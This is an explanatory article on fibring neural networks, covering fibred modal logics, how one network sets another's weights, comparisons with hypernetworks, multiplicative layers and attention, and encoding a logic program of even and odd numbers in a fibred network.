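# Fibring neural networks: linking networks through a symbolic function, and what this offers for safety

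## What are neural networks, symbolic logic and fibring?

Fibring combines systems through a function that maps a state of one system to a state of another. The logician Dov Gabbay developed it for combining logics, in the paper *Fibred semantics and the weaving of logics. Part 1* (1996) and the book *Fibring Logics* (1999). In *Fibring Neural Networks* (2004), he and the computer scientist Artur d'Avila Garcez applied the idea to neural networks. In their architecture, activity inside one network sets the weights of a second, whose output goes back into the first. In 2005, Sebastian Bader, d'Avila Garcez and Pascal Hitzler used such networks to compute logic programs with variables. El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and colleagues formally connected the two kinds of fibring in 2025 by proving a correspondence between fibred networks and fibred modal logics in *From Neural Networks to Logical Theories*,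 a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

Fibring could be useful for AI safety because, if the function between two networks expresses something in logic, people may be able to predict and check what the combined system does. But nearly all the work on fibred networks is theoretical, and most of the experimental evidence comes from other systems that mix networks with logic.

### Neural networks

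A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units, or neurons. Each neuron receives some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products and one further number, the bias. The total is the neuron's input potential ("pre-activation" in newer papers). An activation function turns the potential into the neuron's output, its activation. For example, a neuron with inputs 1 and −1, weights 0.8 and 0.3, and a bias of 0.1 has an input potential of 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. If the activation function is tanh, an S-shaped curve that keeps every output between −1 and 1, the activation is about 0.54.

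Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs. El Harzli and colleagues write this step as hˡ = Wˡxˡ⁻¹ + bˡ and then xˡ = σˡ(hˡ), where x is the list of activations, W the table of weights, b the list of biases, h the list of input potentials and σ the activation function.

The weights come from training. One starts with arbitrary weights, runs the network on examples with known answers, and measures the error as a single number, the loss. Gradient descent then computes how the loss would change if each weight grew slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight w and should return 6 for the input 2. With w = 1 it returns 2, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With a step size of 0.1, w rises by 1.6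 to 2.6, the output becomes 5.2, and the loss falls to 0.64. Training a large network repeats this over many weights and examples, using a procedure called backpropagation to compute the slopes layer by layer.

A neural network's weights normally stay fixed after training. But in fibring, an embedded network stands in for a neuron of another network, its parent, and the embedded network's weights can change with every input to the parent.

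Gradient descent does not attach meanings to weights or neurons. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2020) distinguishes localist representations, in which each concept has its own identifier, from distributed ones, in which a concept is a list of continuous values. Neural networks can be localist but are usually distributed, so there may be no single part of a network that stands for "pedestrian".

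### Rules, variables and sound inference

Symbolic logic starts with symbols whose meanings people have defined. In propositional logic, its simplest form, each symbol stands for a whole statement that is either true or false, and connectives such as "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" join these statements into rules. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, use the rule happy → (coffee ∨ publication), which means that a person can be happy only if they have a coffee or a publication. The three statements have eight possible combinations of true and false, and the rule fails in only one of them, where the person is happy but has neither.

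Networks return numbers, so applying a rule to a network's output requires a logic with degrees of truth. Several such logics exist, and they can give different results. Suppose "happy" has the value 1 and "coffee" and "publication" have 0.5 each. In Łukasiewicz logic, which De Smet and De Raedt use for their illustration, "or" adds the values up to a ceiling of 1, so the rule is fully true. Chen (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, instead computes "or" as a + b − ab, which gives 0.75 for both "coffee or publication" and the rule as a whole. The two versions agree when every value is exactly 0 or 1, but for values in between, the choice of arithmetic affects what counts as breaking the rule.

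Propositional logic cannot express general statements about objects. First-order logic can, because it adds variables, which stand for objects; predicates, which express properties and relations; and the quantifiers "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃). For example, ∀x∀y (Parent(x, y) → Older(x, y)) means that every parent is older than their children. In propositional logic, covering ten known people would take a hundred separate rules, one for each ordered pair, and each new person would require more. According to d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, the neural networks of 2020 could represent propositional logic and some modal logic, but only fragments of first-order logic.

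A rule of inference is sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. From "if the door is locked, the alarm is on" and "the door is locked", we can soundly infer "the alarm is on". It is unsound to infer "the door is locked" from "the alarm is on", because the alarm may be on for another reason. A proof system is sound if all its rules are, and complete if it can derive everything that follows from the premises. A sound derivation can still end in a falsehood if a premise is false, for example if nobody locked the door.

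### Possible worlds and the box operator

Modal logic adds operators for notions such as necessity, time, knowledge and obligation. Its standard semantics uses Kripke models, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Combining Logics* (2007) defines as triples ⟨W, R, V⟩. W is a non-empty set of worlds. R, the accessibility relation, specifies which worlds can be reached from each world. V specifies the worlds where each basic statement is true.

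With the box operator, □, the formula □φ is true at a world w when φ is true at every world accessible from w. Its meaning in English depends on what the worlds are. If they are moments and R leads from each moment to itself and to later ones, □φ means "φ now and from now on". If they are situations that an agent cannot rule out, □φ means "the agent knows that φ", and logicians usually write K instead of □. The diamond formula, ◇φ, is short for ¬□¬φ and means that φ is true in at least one accessible world.

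### Fibring a logic of time with a logic of knowledge

A model of time determines whether sentences about the future are true, and a model of knowledge does the same for sentences about what someone knows. Neither model alone can evaluate "from now on, the guard will know that the door is locked". Gabbay's solution, fibring, leaves both models unchanged and adds a function from the worlds of one to the worlds of the other. When the evaluation reaches an operator that the current model cannot handle, it uses the function to move to a world in the other model and continues there.

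In a small example, p stands for "the door is locked". The time model has two worlds, evening (t1) and night (t2), and someone unlocks the door between them. The knowledge model describes what a guard knows. At k1 the door is locked and the guard has tried the handle, so only k1 is compatible with what the guard knows. At k2 the door is unlocked and the guard has not checked, so both k1 and k2 are compatible.

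| World | Accessible worlds | Is p true? | The function leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 (evening) | t1, t2 | yes | k1 |
| t2 (night) | t2 | no | k2 |
| k1 (guard has checked) | k1 | yes | not needed here |
| k2 (guard has not checked) | k1, k2 | no | not needed here |

The mixed formula □Kp means "now and from now on, the guard knows that the door is locked". We evaluate it at t1 as follows.

1. The outer operator □ belongs to the logic of time, and t1 is a world of the time model. So Kp must hold at both worlds accessible from t1, which are t1 and t2.
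2. At t1 the time model has no accessibility relation for K. The function leads to k1. The only world accessible from k1 is k1 itself, and p is true there, so Kp holds at t1.
3. At t2 the function leads to k2. Both k1 and k2 are accessible from k2, and p is false at k2. So Kp fails at t2.
4. Since Kp fails at one of the two accessible times, □Kp is false at t1.

Evaluating a formula with the operators in the reverse order, K□p ("the guard knows that the door will stay locked"), starts in the knowledge model and needs a second function that maps back to the time model. With both functions, we can nest the operators to any depth.

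If we keep both models the same but change one entry of the function, so that t2 leads to k1 instead of k2, step 3 succeeds and □Kp becomes true at t1. But the door is unlocked at t2, so the guard "knows" something false at that hour. This cannot happen inside the knowledge model, because each of its worlds is accessible from itself, so whatever the guard knows at a world must be true there. Linking the models through this function breaks the law Kp → p, which held in the knowledge model alone.

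The usual solution is to restrict the function. We can require it to connect only worlds that agree on the basic statements, which Gabbay called dovetailing. The changed function above would not meet this requirement. Padmanabhan and Governatori, in *A Fibred Tableau Calculus for BDI Logics*, see the ability to add such conditions as the method's main advantage for modelling agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. By constraining the function, they can impose principles that link the component logics, for instance that an agent desires whatever it intends. An older method, fusion, puts two accessibility relations on one shared set of worlds, so it has no function to constrain.

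Fibring two well-behaved logics does not always produce a well-behaved one, even though every part of a logic has an exact definition. Gabbay proved in 1996 that several good properties transfer from the components to the combination for a broad class of modal and related logics. One of these is decidability, the existence of a procedure that always ends with a correct yes or no. In *Fibring Semantic Tableaux*, Beckert and Gabbay consider a wider range of logics, including first-order logic, and give conditions under which sound and complete proof methods for two logics yield a sound and complete method for their combination. They also warn that a fibred logic may be undecidable even when both components are decidable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no systematic way to obtain the axioms of a fibred logic, and some combinations need extra "bridge principles"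 to make the axioms complete.

### Neurosymbolic AI

Fibring neural networks is part of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic representation and logical reasoning. Researchers combine the two because they have roughly opposite weaknesses. According to *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), neural networks generalise from partial and noisy data but often lack explicit reasoning, while symbolic systems reason soundly but fail when information is incomplete and become too slow in complex settings.

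There is less agreement on what counts as a combination. Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017), in *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, list different aims: to implement a logic in a network, to describe a network in logical terms, or to build a learning system with features of both. De Smet and De Raedt complain of an "alphabet soup" of systems without an agreed definition, and propose a calculation as the definition. For every way of assigning values to the symbols, a logical score is multiplied by the network's degree of belief in that assignment, and the results are added up. In their example, a network takes a camera image from a mathematics department and returns a probability for each of "happy", "coffee" and "publication". If the probabilities are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the three are independent, the rule from earlier fails only when both coffee and publication are missing.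 That has probability 0.25, so the rule holds with probability 0.75.

For safety, it matters more where the reasoning happens. In an integrative system the network itself carries out the logic, while in a hybrid system the network exchanges messages with a separate symbolic program. Chen built an example of each, neither of them fibred.

Chen's integrative system is a network in which every neuron takes two inputs, a and b, and computes σ(w₁a + w₂b + w₃ab + w₄), where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. After training, one feeds each neuron the four possible pairs of 0 and 1 and rounds the outputs. The four rounded outputs show which of the sixteen possible logic gates, such as AND or OR, the neuron represents, so a person can read the finished network as a circuit, gate by gate. On a small breast-cancer dataset, the system reached 78.6% accuracy against 75.3% for an ordinary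 network, and on a larger census dataset the two performed equally well. Chen cautions that a circuit becomes harder to read as it grows and lacks the broad knowledge of a language model.

The hybrid system keeps the language model, which writes down premises for a question such as "Was Jackson Pollock trained by Leonardo da Vinci?" A second model translates the premises into a formal language, and a logic program called Clingo derives the answer. If the premises and the translation are right, the answer must be right. However, the system scored 54.5% on a set of general-knowledge questions, while the same small 2023 language model scored 60.6% reasoning in plain English. Chen traces the gap mostly to translations that were grammatical but wrong. For instance, one premise might contain "1519" and another "16th century", which the logic program cannot compare. The models are old, so the percentages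 are weak evidence about current ones. The weakness is more general, though, because the logic program's guarantee covers only the steps after translation.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) contrasts hybrids with neurosymbolic architectures, which it describes as tightly coupled, whereas Besold and colleagues use "tightly-coupled hybrid" for a network that has a logical interpretation. By Chen's definitions, a fibred network is closer to an integrative system, since both ends of the link are networks and the design needs no outside solver. Besold and colleagues suggest a pairing like the one with the guard, in which fibring would combine a group of networks that represents a theory of time with another that represents what an agent knows.

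The parallel between fibring logics and fibring networks is limited. A fibring function between logics maps worlds to worlds, and each world has a list of the statements true there, so the mapping has a logical reading from the outset. In the 2004 paper, the function between networks maps a neuron's input potential to a set of weights, with no statements involved. In the examples that d'Avila Garcez and Gabbay work through, it multiplies the embedded network's weights by that potential. If the potential is 0.6, weights of 0.5 and −2 become 0.3 and −1.2.

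The two authors hoped to represent rules such as (a → b) → c, with the inner implication in the embedded network and the outer one in the parent, but they left open which logics fibred networks could represent. The multiplication works without any interpretation, but the link is symbolic only if someone supplies one. For example, they could specify that a potential above 0.5 at this neuron means "the door is locked" and that the weights it selects implement the rule for locked doors.

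## How does one network set the weights of another, and what does that add?

d'Avila Garcez and Gabbay write the fibring function from network A to network B as ϕ: I → W, where I is the input potential of one neuron in A and W is the set of weights of B. That neuron still adds up its weighted inputs, but its activation function no longer plays any part, because B's output takes the place of its activation.

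Their definition covers networks that have a single output neuron and are feedforward, meaning activity flows only from input to output. ϕ can be any rule that turns a number into weights. The authors say the right choice depends on the problem, but all their examples use the multiplication rule, ϕ(W) = I · W.

B also receives its own input from outside A. The authors imagine a robot in which A, part of the visual system, would process the camera image, and B, part of the planning system, would process the planning problem. The potential of one neuron in A would change how B plans. In the 2025 definition by El Harzli and colleagues, which arranges the networks in a tree, the fibring function supplies B's input as well as its weights.

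### The multiplication rule in numbers

Suppose B has two inputs, one hidden neuron with tanh activation, and one linear output neuron, which passes its potential on unchanged, with no biases. The weights into the hidden neuron are again 0.5 and −2, and the weight into the output neuron is 1. With the inputs 1 and −1, B alone returns tanh(0.5 + 2) ≈ 0.99. If the potential of A's neuron is 0.6, the three weights become 0.3, −1.2 and 0.6, and B returns 0.6 × tanh(0.3 + 1.2) ≈ 0.54. At a potential of 1, B works as it did alone, and at 0 it returns 0 for any inputs.

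A potential of −0.6 also gives 0.54, because both layers of weights change sign and the two changes cancel. An embedded network of this shape therefore gives the same output for a positive potential and a negative one of the same size. If a designer used a positive potential to mean "the door is locked" and a negative one to mean "the door is unlocked", B would return the same answer in both cases.

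In the paper's simpler main example, A and B each have one input neuron, one hidden neuron and one output neuron. All the neurons are linear and all the weights are 1, so each network on its own returns its input. When the networks are fibred, B's output replaces the activation of A's input neuron. If A receives 3, the potential of its input neuron is 3, and ϕ changes both of B's weights from 1 to 3. An input of 1 to B then becomes 3 at the hidden neuron and 9 at the output, and the 9 passes through the rest of A unchanged. In general, the output is A's input squared, multiplied by B's input, so with B's input fixed at 1, the fibred network squares A's input.

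In the formal definition, ϕ multiplies B's current weights by the input and overwrites them, so after an input of 3 the weights stay at 3. If the next input is 4, the weights become 12 and the output is 144 instead of 16. The authors deal with this by feeding in the reciprocal after each number. The sequence 3, 1/3, 4, 1/4 gives the outputs 9, 1, 16, 1, because each reciprocal returns the weights to 1. But an input of 0 has no reciprocal, and it sets the weights to 0, which no later multiplication can undo. It would be simpler to keep a copy of B's original weights and apply ϕ to that copy every time. The output would then be x² for every x, in any order.

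### Networks inside embedded networks

An embedded network can itself contain an embedded network. The authors illustrate this with three networks, A, B and C, of the same shape as before. B replaces A's output neuron, X, and C replaces B's output neuron, Y. Every weight starts at 1 except the first weight of A, which is √a for some positive number a. With a = 2, an input of 3 to A, and inputs of 1 to B and C, the computation runs as follows.

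1. A computes the potential of X, which is 3 × √2 ≈ 4.24.
2. The fibring function from A to B multiplies B's weights by this number, so both become 4.24.
3. B runs on its own input as far as Y. The potential of Y is 4.24 × 4.24, which is exactly 18 before rounding. If there were no third network, 18 would be the output of the whole system.
4. The fibring function from B to C sets both of C's weights to 18.
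5. C runs to the end and returns 18 × 18 = 324.
6. The 324 replaces the output of Y and so becomes the output of B. It then replaces the output of X and becomes the output of A.

Two nested networks compute ax², and three compute a²x⁴. Networks nested to any depth run in the same order. Each outer network runs until it reaches the neuron that another network replaces, and the potential at that neuron sets the weights of the network one level down. The innermost network runs as an ordinary network, and each outer network finishes once it has the output from the level below. The evaluation of □Kp for the guard moved between its two models in the same way.

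The authors use embedded networks to build any polynomial (a sum of terms such as 2x³ or −x). For a term axʲ with j ≥ 2, the embedded network has two inputs fixed at 1, followed by j − 1 hidden neurons in a row and an output neuron. The two weights into the first hidden neuron are a/2 each, and all the others are 1. The multiplication rule then multiplies every weight by x. For 2x³ at x = 2, the network has two hidden neurons, and every weight starts at 1 and becomes 2.

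| Neuron | Calculation | Value | General formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden neuron | 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 | 4 | ax |
| Second hidden neuron | 2 × 4 | 8 | ax² |
| Output neuron | 2 × 8 | 16 | ax³ |

Each layer of weights contributes one factor of x, so the exponent equals the number of layers. A parent network adds up the terms. To compute 2x³ − x + 5, it takes the cubic term from its embedded network and produces −x and 5 with ordinary weights. At x = 2 it returns 16 − 2 + 5 = 19. This construction computes the polynomial exactly, whereas the paper's proposition is only that fibred networks can approximate any polynomial to any accuracy.

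### Are fibred networks more expressive?

D'Avila Garcez and Gabbay conclude from this result that fibred networks are more expressive than standard feedforward networks, and El Harzli and colleagues repeat the claim two decades later. The claim is correct in a particular sense but weaker than it sounds.

Standard networks are already universal approximators. With enough hidden neurons, they can approximate any continuous function to within any chosen margin of error across a bounded range of inputs. For example, a standard network can approximate x² for inputs between 0 and 10. Fibring cannot improve on this when the inputs stay within known limits and a small error is acceptable.

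Outside that range the two differ. Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which returns max(0, x), so their graphs are made of straight pieces. If such a network connects the points of x² at the whole numbers from 0 to 10, its error between those points is at most 0.25. Beyond 10, its graph continues in a straight line with a slope of 19, so at x = 100 it returns 1,810, while the fibred network returns exactly 10,000, the correct answer. Adding neurons would only move the point where the line begins. A network with tanh neurons in its last hidden layer also fails, because its output cannot rise above a fixed limit.

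Exactness for every input holds only in the mathematical model, because numbers on a real computer have limited size and precision. The result also covers only a limited class of functions, because with linear neurons the multiplication rule can produce only polynomials. It cannot, for example, reproduce a sine wave along the whole number line.

A freer choice of ϕ would remove this limit, but it would make the claim trivial. The definition allows any function from potentials to weights, so ϕ could set the first weight of B to sin x and the second to 1. With an input of 1, B would then return sin x exactly, but only because ϕ had already computed it. The polynomial result is informative because the multiplication rule is so simple.

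### The gain comes from multiplication

The 2004 paper attributes the extra expressiveness to recursion, meaning networks inside networks, and to B's weights changing while A runs. *On Gabbay's Fibring Methodology for Bayesian and Neural Networks* (d'Avila Garcez, 2004) adds that a fibred network cannot be flattened into an equivalent network that has no embedded networks, even if the fibring function only multiplies.

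That is true if the flattened network has to consist of standard neurons, which multiply their inputs by fixed weights and never by each other. If we allow neurons that multiply two inputs together, we can easily flatten the squaring example: one neuron multiplies A's input by itself, and another multiplies the result by B's input. Conversely, if we keep the embedding but make ϕ return the same weights every time, B becomes an ordinary part of a larger feedforward network and the gain disappears. The gain therefore comes from multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input.

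Researchers had long used such products without any connection to logic. *Gated networks* (Sigaud, Masson and colleagues, 2015) surveys networks that multiply the outputs of two or more neurons. Early versions learned how two inputs, such as the pixels of two images, were related.

Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, prove a result very close to the one from 2004. If x is the input and z is some context, a standard layer can only add their contributions. A multiplicative layer also multiplies them, computing zᵀWx + zᵀU + Vx + b, which for single numbers is wzx + uz + vx + b. Setting w to 1, the other coefficients to 0, and z equal to x gives x². Every ReLU network is equivalent to some multiplicative network with w = 0, but no ReLU network computes x² exactly, so multiplicative networks can represent strictly more functions.

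Their proof of the second half relies on each ReLU neuron having a kink, a point where the slope of its output suddenly changes, whereas x² is smooth. This step is slightly loose because kinks can cancel, as in max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. The theorem still holds, because a ReLU network's graph consists of finitely many straight pieces and no part of a parabola is straight.

Jayakumar and colleagues see little value in a larger set of exact functions by itself, since adding an exotic activation function enlarges the set trivially. A single neuron that squares its potential would also be enough for the example from 2004. They care more about how large a network has to be. They trained networks of different sizes on three simple functions of two inputs and recorded how many parameters each needed to bring the mean squared error down to 0.1. For the dot product, which multiplies two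 lists entry by entry and adds the results, and for gating, where one input controls how much of the other gets through, the number of parameters seemed to grow exponentially with input length in a standard network and quadratically in a multiplicative one. The standard network was better for plain addition.

This suggests a more practical reason to use fibring than its ability to compute squares exactly. If one network's activity should change how another processes its input, a multiplicative link may need far fewer parameters than a standard network that receives both inputs side by side.

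The link in the squaring example multiplies but has no stated meaning. An example in d'Avila Garcez's January 2004 paper uses a link that has a stated meaning but does not multiply. Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, breaks into Carla's house and takes some of hers. One neuron represents the argument that Hal is endangering Carla's life. A Bayesian network, which stores how likely one event is given another, supplies the probability that Hal can replace the insulin in time if Carla has plenty. The fibring function subtracts this probability from the neuron's activation, so an activation of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5 leave 0.3. The link's meaning is clear, but an ordinary connection with a weight of −1 would do the same subtraction if it received the probability as an input. Greater expressiveness and logical meaning are therefore separate properties of a fibring function, and the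 proof about polynomials concerns only expressiveness.

### Fast weights and hypernetworks

In 1992, before fibring, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed fast weights, where a "slow" network learns to produce weight changes for a "fast" network depending on the context. According to *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016), the experiments of the time were small, and the version for recurrent networks, which feed their own earlier activity back in as input, was mainly a thought experiment. The slow network has the same role as A in a fibred network, but it learns which changes to make, whereas the designers of fibred networks in 2004 chose the rule themselves.

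Ha and colleagues developed the idea for larger models and called the network that produces the weights a hypernetwork. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) formally describes the scheme that *HyperNetworks* and later work share. The hypernetwork g takes a context z and returns weights for a primary network f, which processes the data x, so the output is f(x; g(z)). In the same notation, an embedded network returns f(x; ϕ(I)). During training, backpropagation passes the error back through f and then through g, so g learns to produce weights that make f accurate.

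The context can be almost anything. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) lists task descriptions, class labels, descriptions of the primary network's structure, and random noise. People have agreed on what a class label means, but training alone determines which weights the hypernetwork produces for it.

One experiment in *HyperNetworks* used a hypernetwork to save parameters. The hypernetwork had 4,240 parameters and generated 12,544 weights for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its context was a list of four learned numbers that did not depend on the input, so the weights were the same for every image. The digit network was 99.24% accurate, compared with 99.28% for the conventional version.

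The paper's dynamic hypernetworks are closer to fibring. At each step of a sequence, the hypernetwork takes the current input and the main network's previous state and produces the main network's weights for that step. Generating complete weight tables took too much memory, so Ha and colleagues kept one table and had the hypernetwork multiply each row by a separate factor. For a table with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the factors 0.5 and 2 give (0.5, 1) and (6, 8). The multiplication rule in a fibred network has only one factor, so a potential of 0.5 would give (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 2). The hypernetwork is more flexible in this respect, and it learns its factors from data.

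The clearest structural difference between a hypernetwork and a fibred network is where the second network's output goes. In a hypernetwork, the primary network's output is the final answer. In a fibred network, B's output goes back into A, which may have further layers to compute. If B replaces a neuron before A's output, A can combine B's output with the activations of its other neurons. If B replaces A's output neuron, as in the nested example, B's output is the final answer, and the system is a hypernetwork with a fixed rule for producing weights.

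### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain a related kind of multiplication. Their input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a list of numbers. Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens and turns the scores into coefficients that set how much each token contributes to the next layer.

El Harzli and colleagues analyse hard attention, which gives all the attention weight to the token with the highest score, or divides it equally if there is a tie. With scores of 2, 5 and 5, the coefficients are 0, ½ and ½. If the three tokens have values of 4, 6 and 10, the result is 8. If another input with the same values raises the first score to 7, the coefficients become 1, 0 and 0, and the result is 4. The layer's learned weights stay the same, but the input changes the factors that multiply them. The multiplication rule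 does the same to the weights of B.

But attention does not replace a neuron with a whole network, and its coefficients come from learned parameters. Attention and fibring also differ in how many inputs interact. According to *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025), ordinary self-attention captures interactions between pairs of inputs. The paper proposes an extension with three-way products for tasks such as predicting a payoff that depends on three agents. In a fibred network, the number of factors depends on the depth and nesting of the embedded networks. The squaring example multiplies three numbers, two of which are the same.

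### Training and the lack of experiments

d'Avila Garcez and Gabbay describe fibring as training B while A runs. This is a loose use of the word, since the fibring function has no error to reduce. In the squaring example, B's weights go from 1 to 3 because the input is 3, and they would do so whether or not this made the output better.

The authors suggest training each network separately, for instance with backpropagation, and fibring them afterwards. They keep the fibring function fixed and leave learning it to future work. With the multiplication rule, this procedure has an obvious problem that the paper does not discuss. B keeps the weights it learned only when the potential in A is 1. Any other potential changes them, and nothing in B's training ensures that it still plans well with the new weights. Large potentials are a particular concern because a small change in A's input can then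 have a large effect on the output.

The arithmetic allows the function to be learned, or the whole system to be trained together. Suppose the rule is ϕ(W) = c · I · W, where c is a number to be learned. In the squaring example with an input of 1, the output is c². If c starts at 0.5 and the correct output is 1, the squared error is 0.56 and its slope with respect to c is −1.5. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 raises c to 0.65, and the error falls to 0.33. Hypernetworks learn in essentially this way. A rule that switches between two sets of weights when the potential passes 0.5 would be harder to learn, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump and so can't guide gradient descent to the right threshold.

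Both 2004 papers say that fibred networks still need to be compared with standard ones in experiments. Which networks to combine, and with which fibring function, was also an open question. *Fewer Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (d'Avila Garcez, 2005) again proposes fibring as a modular way to combine a robot's vision and planning, and says that a lot of work remains. No experiment published since then seems to have trained a fibred network on a real task and compared it with a standard network. El Harzli and colleagues still call fibring "a theoretical concept", and their own results are theorems.

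The nearest experimental evidence comes from networks with learned multiplication. Jayakumar and colleagues trained single models on a small regression problem with many functions at once, some straight lines and some sine waves. A standard network that received the identity of the function as an extra input made little use of it, while a network with a multiplicative layer learned both kinds of function better and from less data. On 30 tasks in a simulated 3D world, a multiplicative layer matched the best previous method, at 73% of the human score. The improvement was about the same when the network had to infer the task from its own internal activity. In language modelling, multiplicative layers lowered a recurrent network's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, from 36.7 to 30.3. However, the network grew from 88 to 110 million parameters, so some of the improvement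 may be due to its size.

These results support the idea that one stream of information can usefully control how a network processes another. They provide little evidence about a fixed fibring function, because in every case training determined what the multiplication did. If a fibred network beat a standard one, the cause might simply be the multiplication, whose benefits are already known. A better comparison would be with a hypernetwork of the same size, which would show whether returning B's output to A helps and how much accuracy is lost when people, rather than training, choose the linking function.

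## How can the linking function carry logical knowledge?

The rule (a → b) → c is the only piece of logic in the 2004 paper on fibred networks. d'Avila Garcez and Gabbay sketch it in their introduction, without giving weights, a fibring function or a proof.

With ordinary true-or-false implication, the rule does not need fibring. A neuron that returns 1 if b − a + 0.5 is above 0, and 0 otherwise, computes a → b, because it returns 0 only when a is 1 and b is 0. A second such neuron, with the first neuron's output in place of a and c in place of b, computes the whole rule, (a → b) → c. All the weights are fixed, so this is a standard two-layer network.

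Fibring is more useful when the inner implication is a relationship that may or may not hold in the world. Gabbay and Williamson (2004), in *Recursive Causality in Bayesian Networks and Self-Fibring Networks*, give the example that smoking causes cancer, and that this fact causes governments to restrict tobacco advertising. Whether a particular smoker has cancer does not settle whether smoking causes cancer, so the inner implication needs its own network. They therefore let a node of a Bayesian network have other Bayesian networks as its values. For instance, a node for agricultural policy has two possible values, a small network in which farming leads to a subsidy and another in which farming and subsidies are unrelated. This link is symbolic at both ends, since the node's value stands for a policy and the network it selects describes what that policy does.

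Converting an inner network back to a single value is harder. Suppose an inner Bayesian network gives a probability of cancer of 0.15 for smokers and 0.01 for everyone else. These two numbers are not a truth value for "smoking causes cancer", so the designer has to choose how to turn them into one. Gabbay and Williamson use a fibring function that returns "yes" if the probability of the effect depends on the cause at all, and "no" otherwise. It returns "yes" here, but it would also return "yes" for 0.0101 and 0.01. This mismatch between probabilities and truth values doesn't arise in neural networks, because every network returns numbers and every neuron accepts them.

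### McCarthy's objection

None of these rules contains a variable, and the lack of variables was an old complaint about neural networks. The computer scientist John McCarthy made it in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), a commentary on Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). He wrote that the networks he had seen suffered from a "unary or even propositional fixation". One of them classified rooms from facts about a single room, such as whether it contained a stove. Such facts cannot express that a butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room. He thought that handling the pantry might require building a new network and throwing the old one away.

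McCarthy wanted representations to have "elaboration tolerance", meaning that people can extend them to cover something new. His other example was NETtalk, a network with 20,000 weights that turned written English into speech. If we tell English speakers that the letter Q in Chinese names stands for a "ch" sound, they can immediately read the names aloud correctly, and they surely do not need to adjust thousands of connections to do so. Current language models can also follow such an instruction without changing their weights. This answers the practical part of McCarthy's complaint, but it does not provide a representation in which a person can find the variable and the rule.

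Alan Prince and Steven Pinker raised a related problem in another commentary on Smolensky. If a network represents a scene only as a set of active features, a green circle near a red square produces the same features as a red circle near a green square. The network also has to record which colour belongs to which shape, a task researchers call variable binding.

In 2005, d'Avila Garcez replied to McCarthy by pointing to earlier work in which a separate small network represents each possible world, and connections between the networks represent the accessibility relation. Since accessibility is a relation between two worlds, these networks already go beyond propositions. However, they need a new copy of a concept for every world, so an infinite domain such as the natural numbers would require infinitely many copies. He proposed instead mapping the instances of a variable to real numbers and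 using these as inputs. Other researchers had already proved that some neural network approximates the meaning of a given logic program in this way, but their theorem gave no method for finding the network. Fibring provided a method for building one.

### A logic program inside a fibred network

Bader, Garcez and Hitzler (2005), in *Computing First-Order Logic Programs by Fibring Artificial Neural Networks*, translate logic programs into fibred networks. A logic program is a list of clauses, each with a head that is true if everything in its body is true. Their worked example defines even and odd numbers:

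- even(0)
- even(X + 1) ← not even(X)
- odd(X + 1) ← even(X)

The arrow means "if", and X stands for any natural number. The three clauses therefore cover infinitely many statements, such as even(7) and odd(12).

The translation depends on two encoding choices. The designer first numbers all the statements and calls each statement's number its level. In the example, even(0) has level 1, odd(0) level 2, even(1) level 3, odd(1) level 4, and so on. The designer then represents any set of true statements as one real number by adding 3⁻ⁿ for each true statement of level n. If only even(0) and odd(1) are true, the number is 1/3 + 1/81 ≈ 0.3457. Powers of 2 would not work, because two different sets could get the same number: level 1 alone would give 1/2, and so would all the other levels together.

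The network holds such a number, which we can call I and start at 0. It then repeats the following steps.

1. A counter increases n by 1, which selects the next statement.
2. Each clause has its own subnetwork, which contains a gate. The gate returns 1 if the statement at level n matches the head of the clause.
3. The subnetwork also contains a filter for each condition in the body. The filter returns 1 if I satisfies the condition.
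4. If the gate and all the filters of some clause return 1, the statement is true, and the network adds 3⁻ⁿ to I.

For the first six levels, the program gives these results.

| Level | Statement | What the matching clause requires | True? | I afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | even(0) | nothing | yes | 0.3333 |
| 2 | odd(0) | no clause matches | no | 0.3333 |
| 3 | even(1) | even(0) is false | no | 0.3333 |
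| 4 | odd(1) | even(0) is true | yes | 0.3457 |
| 5 | even(2) | even(1) is false | yes | 0.3498 |
| 6 | odd(2) | even(1) is true | no | 0.3498 |

The pattern repeats every four levels, and I approaches exactly 0.35. This single number encodes whether each natural number is even and whether it is odd.

Fibring happens at the gates and filters, because the counter sets their weights. At level 5, the filter checks whether even(1), which has level 3, is true under I = 0.3457. It multiplies I by 9, which gives 3.11, drops the decimals and divides by 9. The result, 0.3333, is the part of I that comes from levels 1 and 2. Adding 1/27, the value of level 3, gives 0.3704. If even(1) were true, I would be at least this large. It is smaller, so even(1) is false and even(2) is true. The multipliers and the 1/27 are powers of 3 that depend on the level, so they have to change each time the counter moves.

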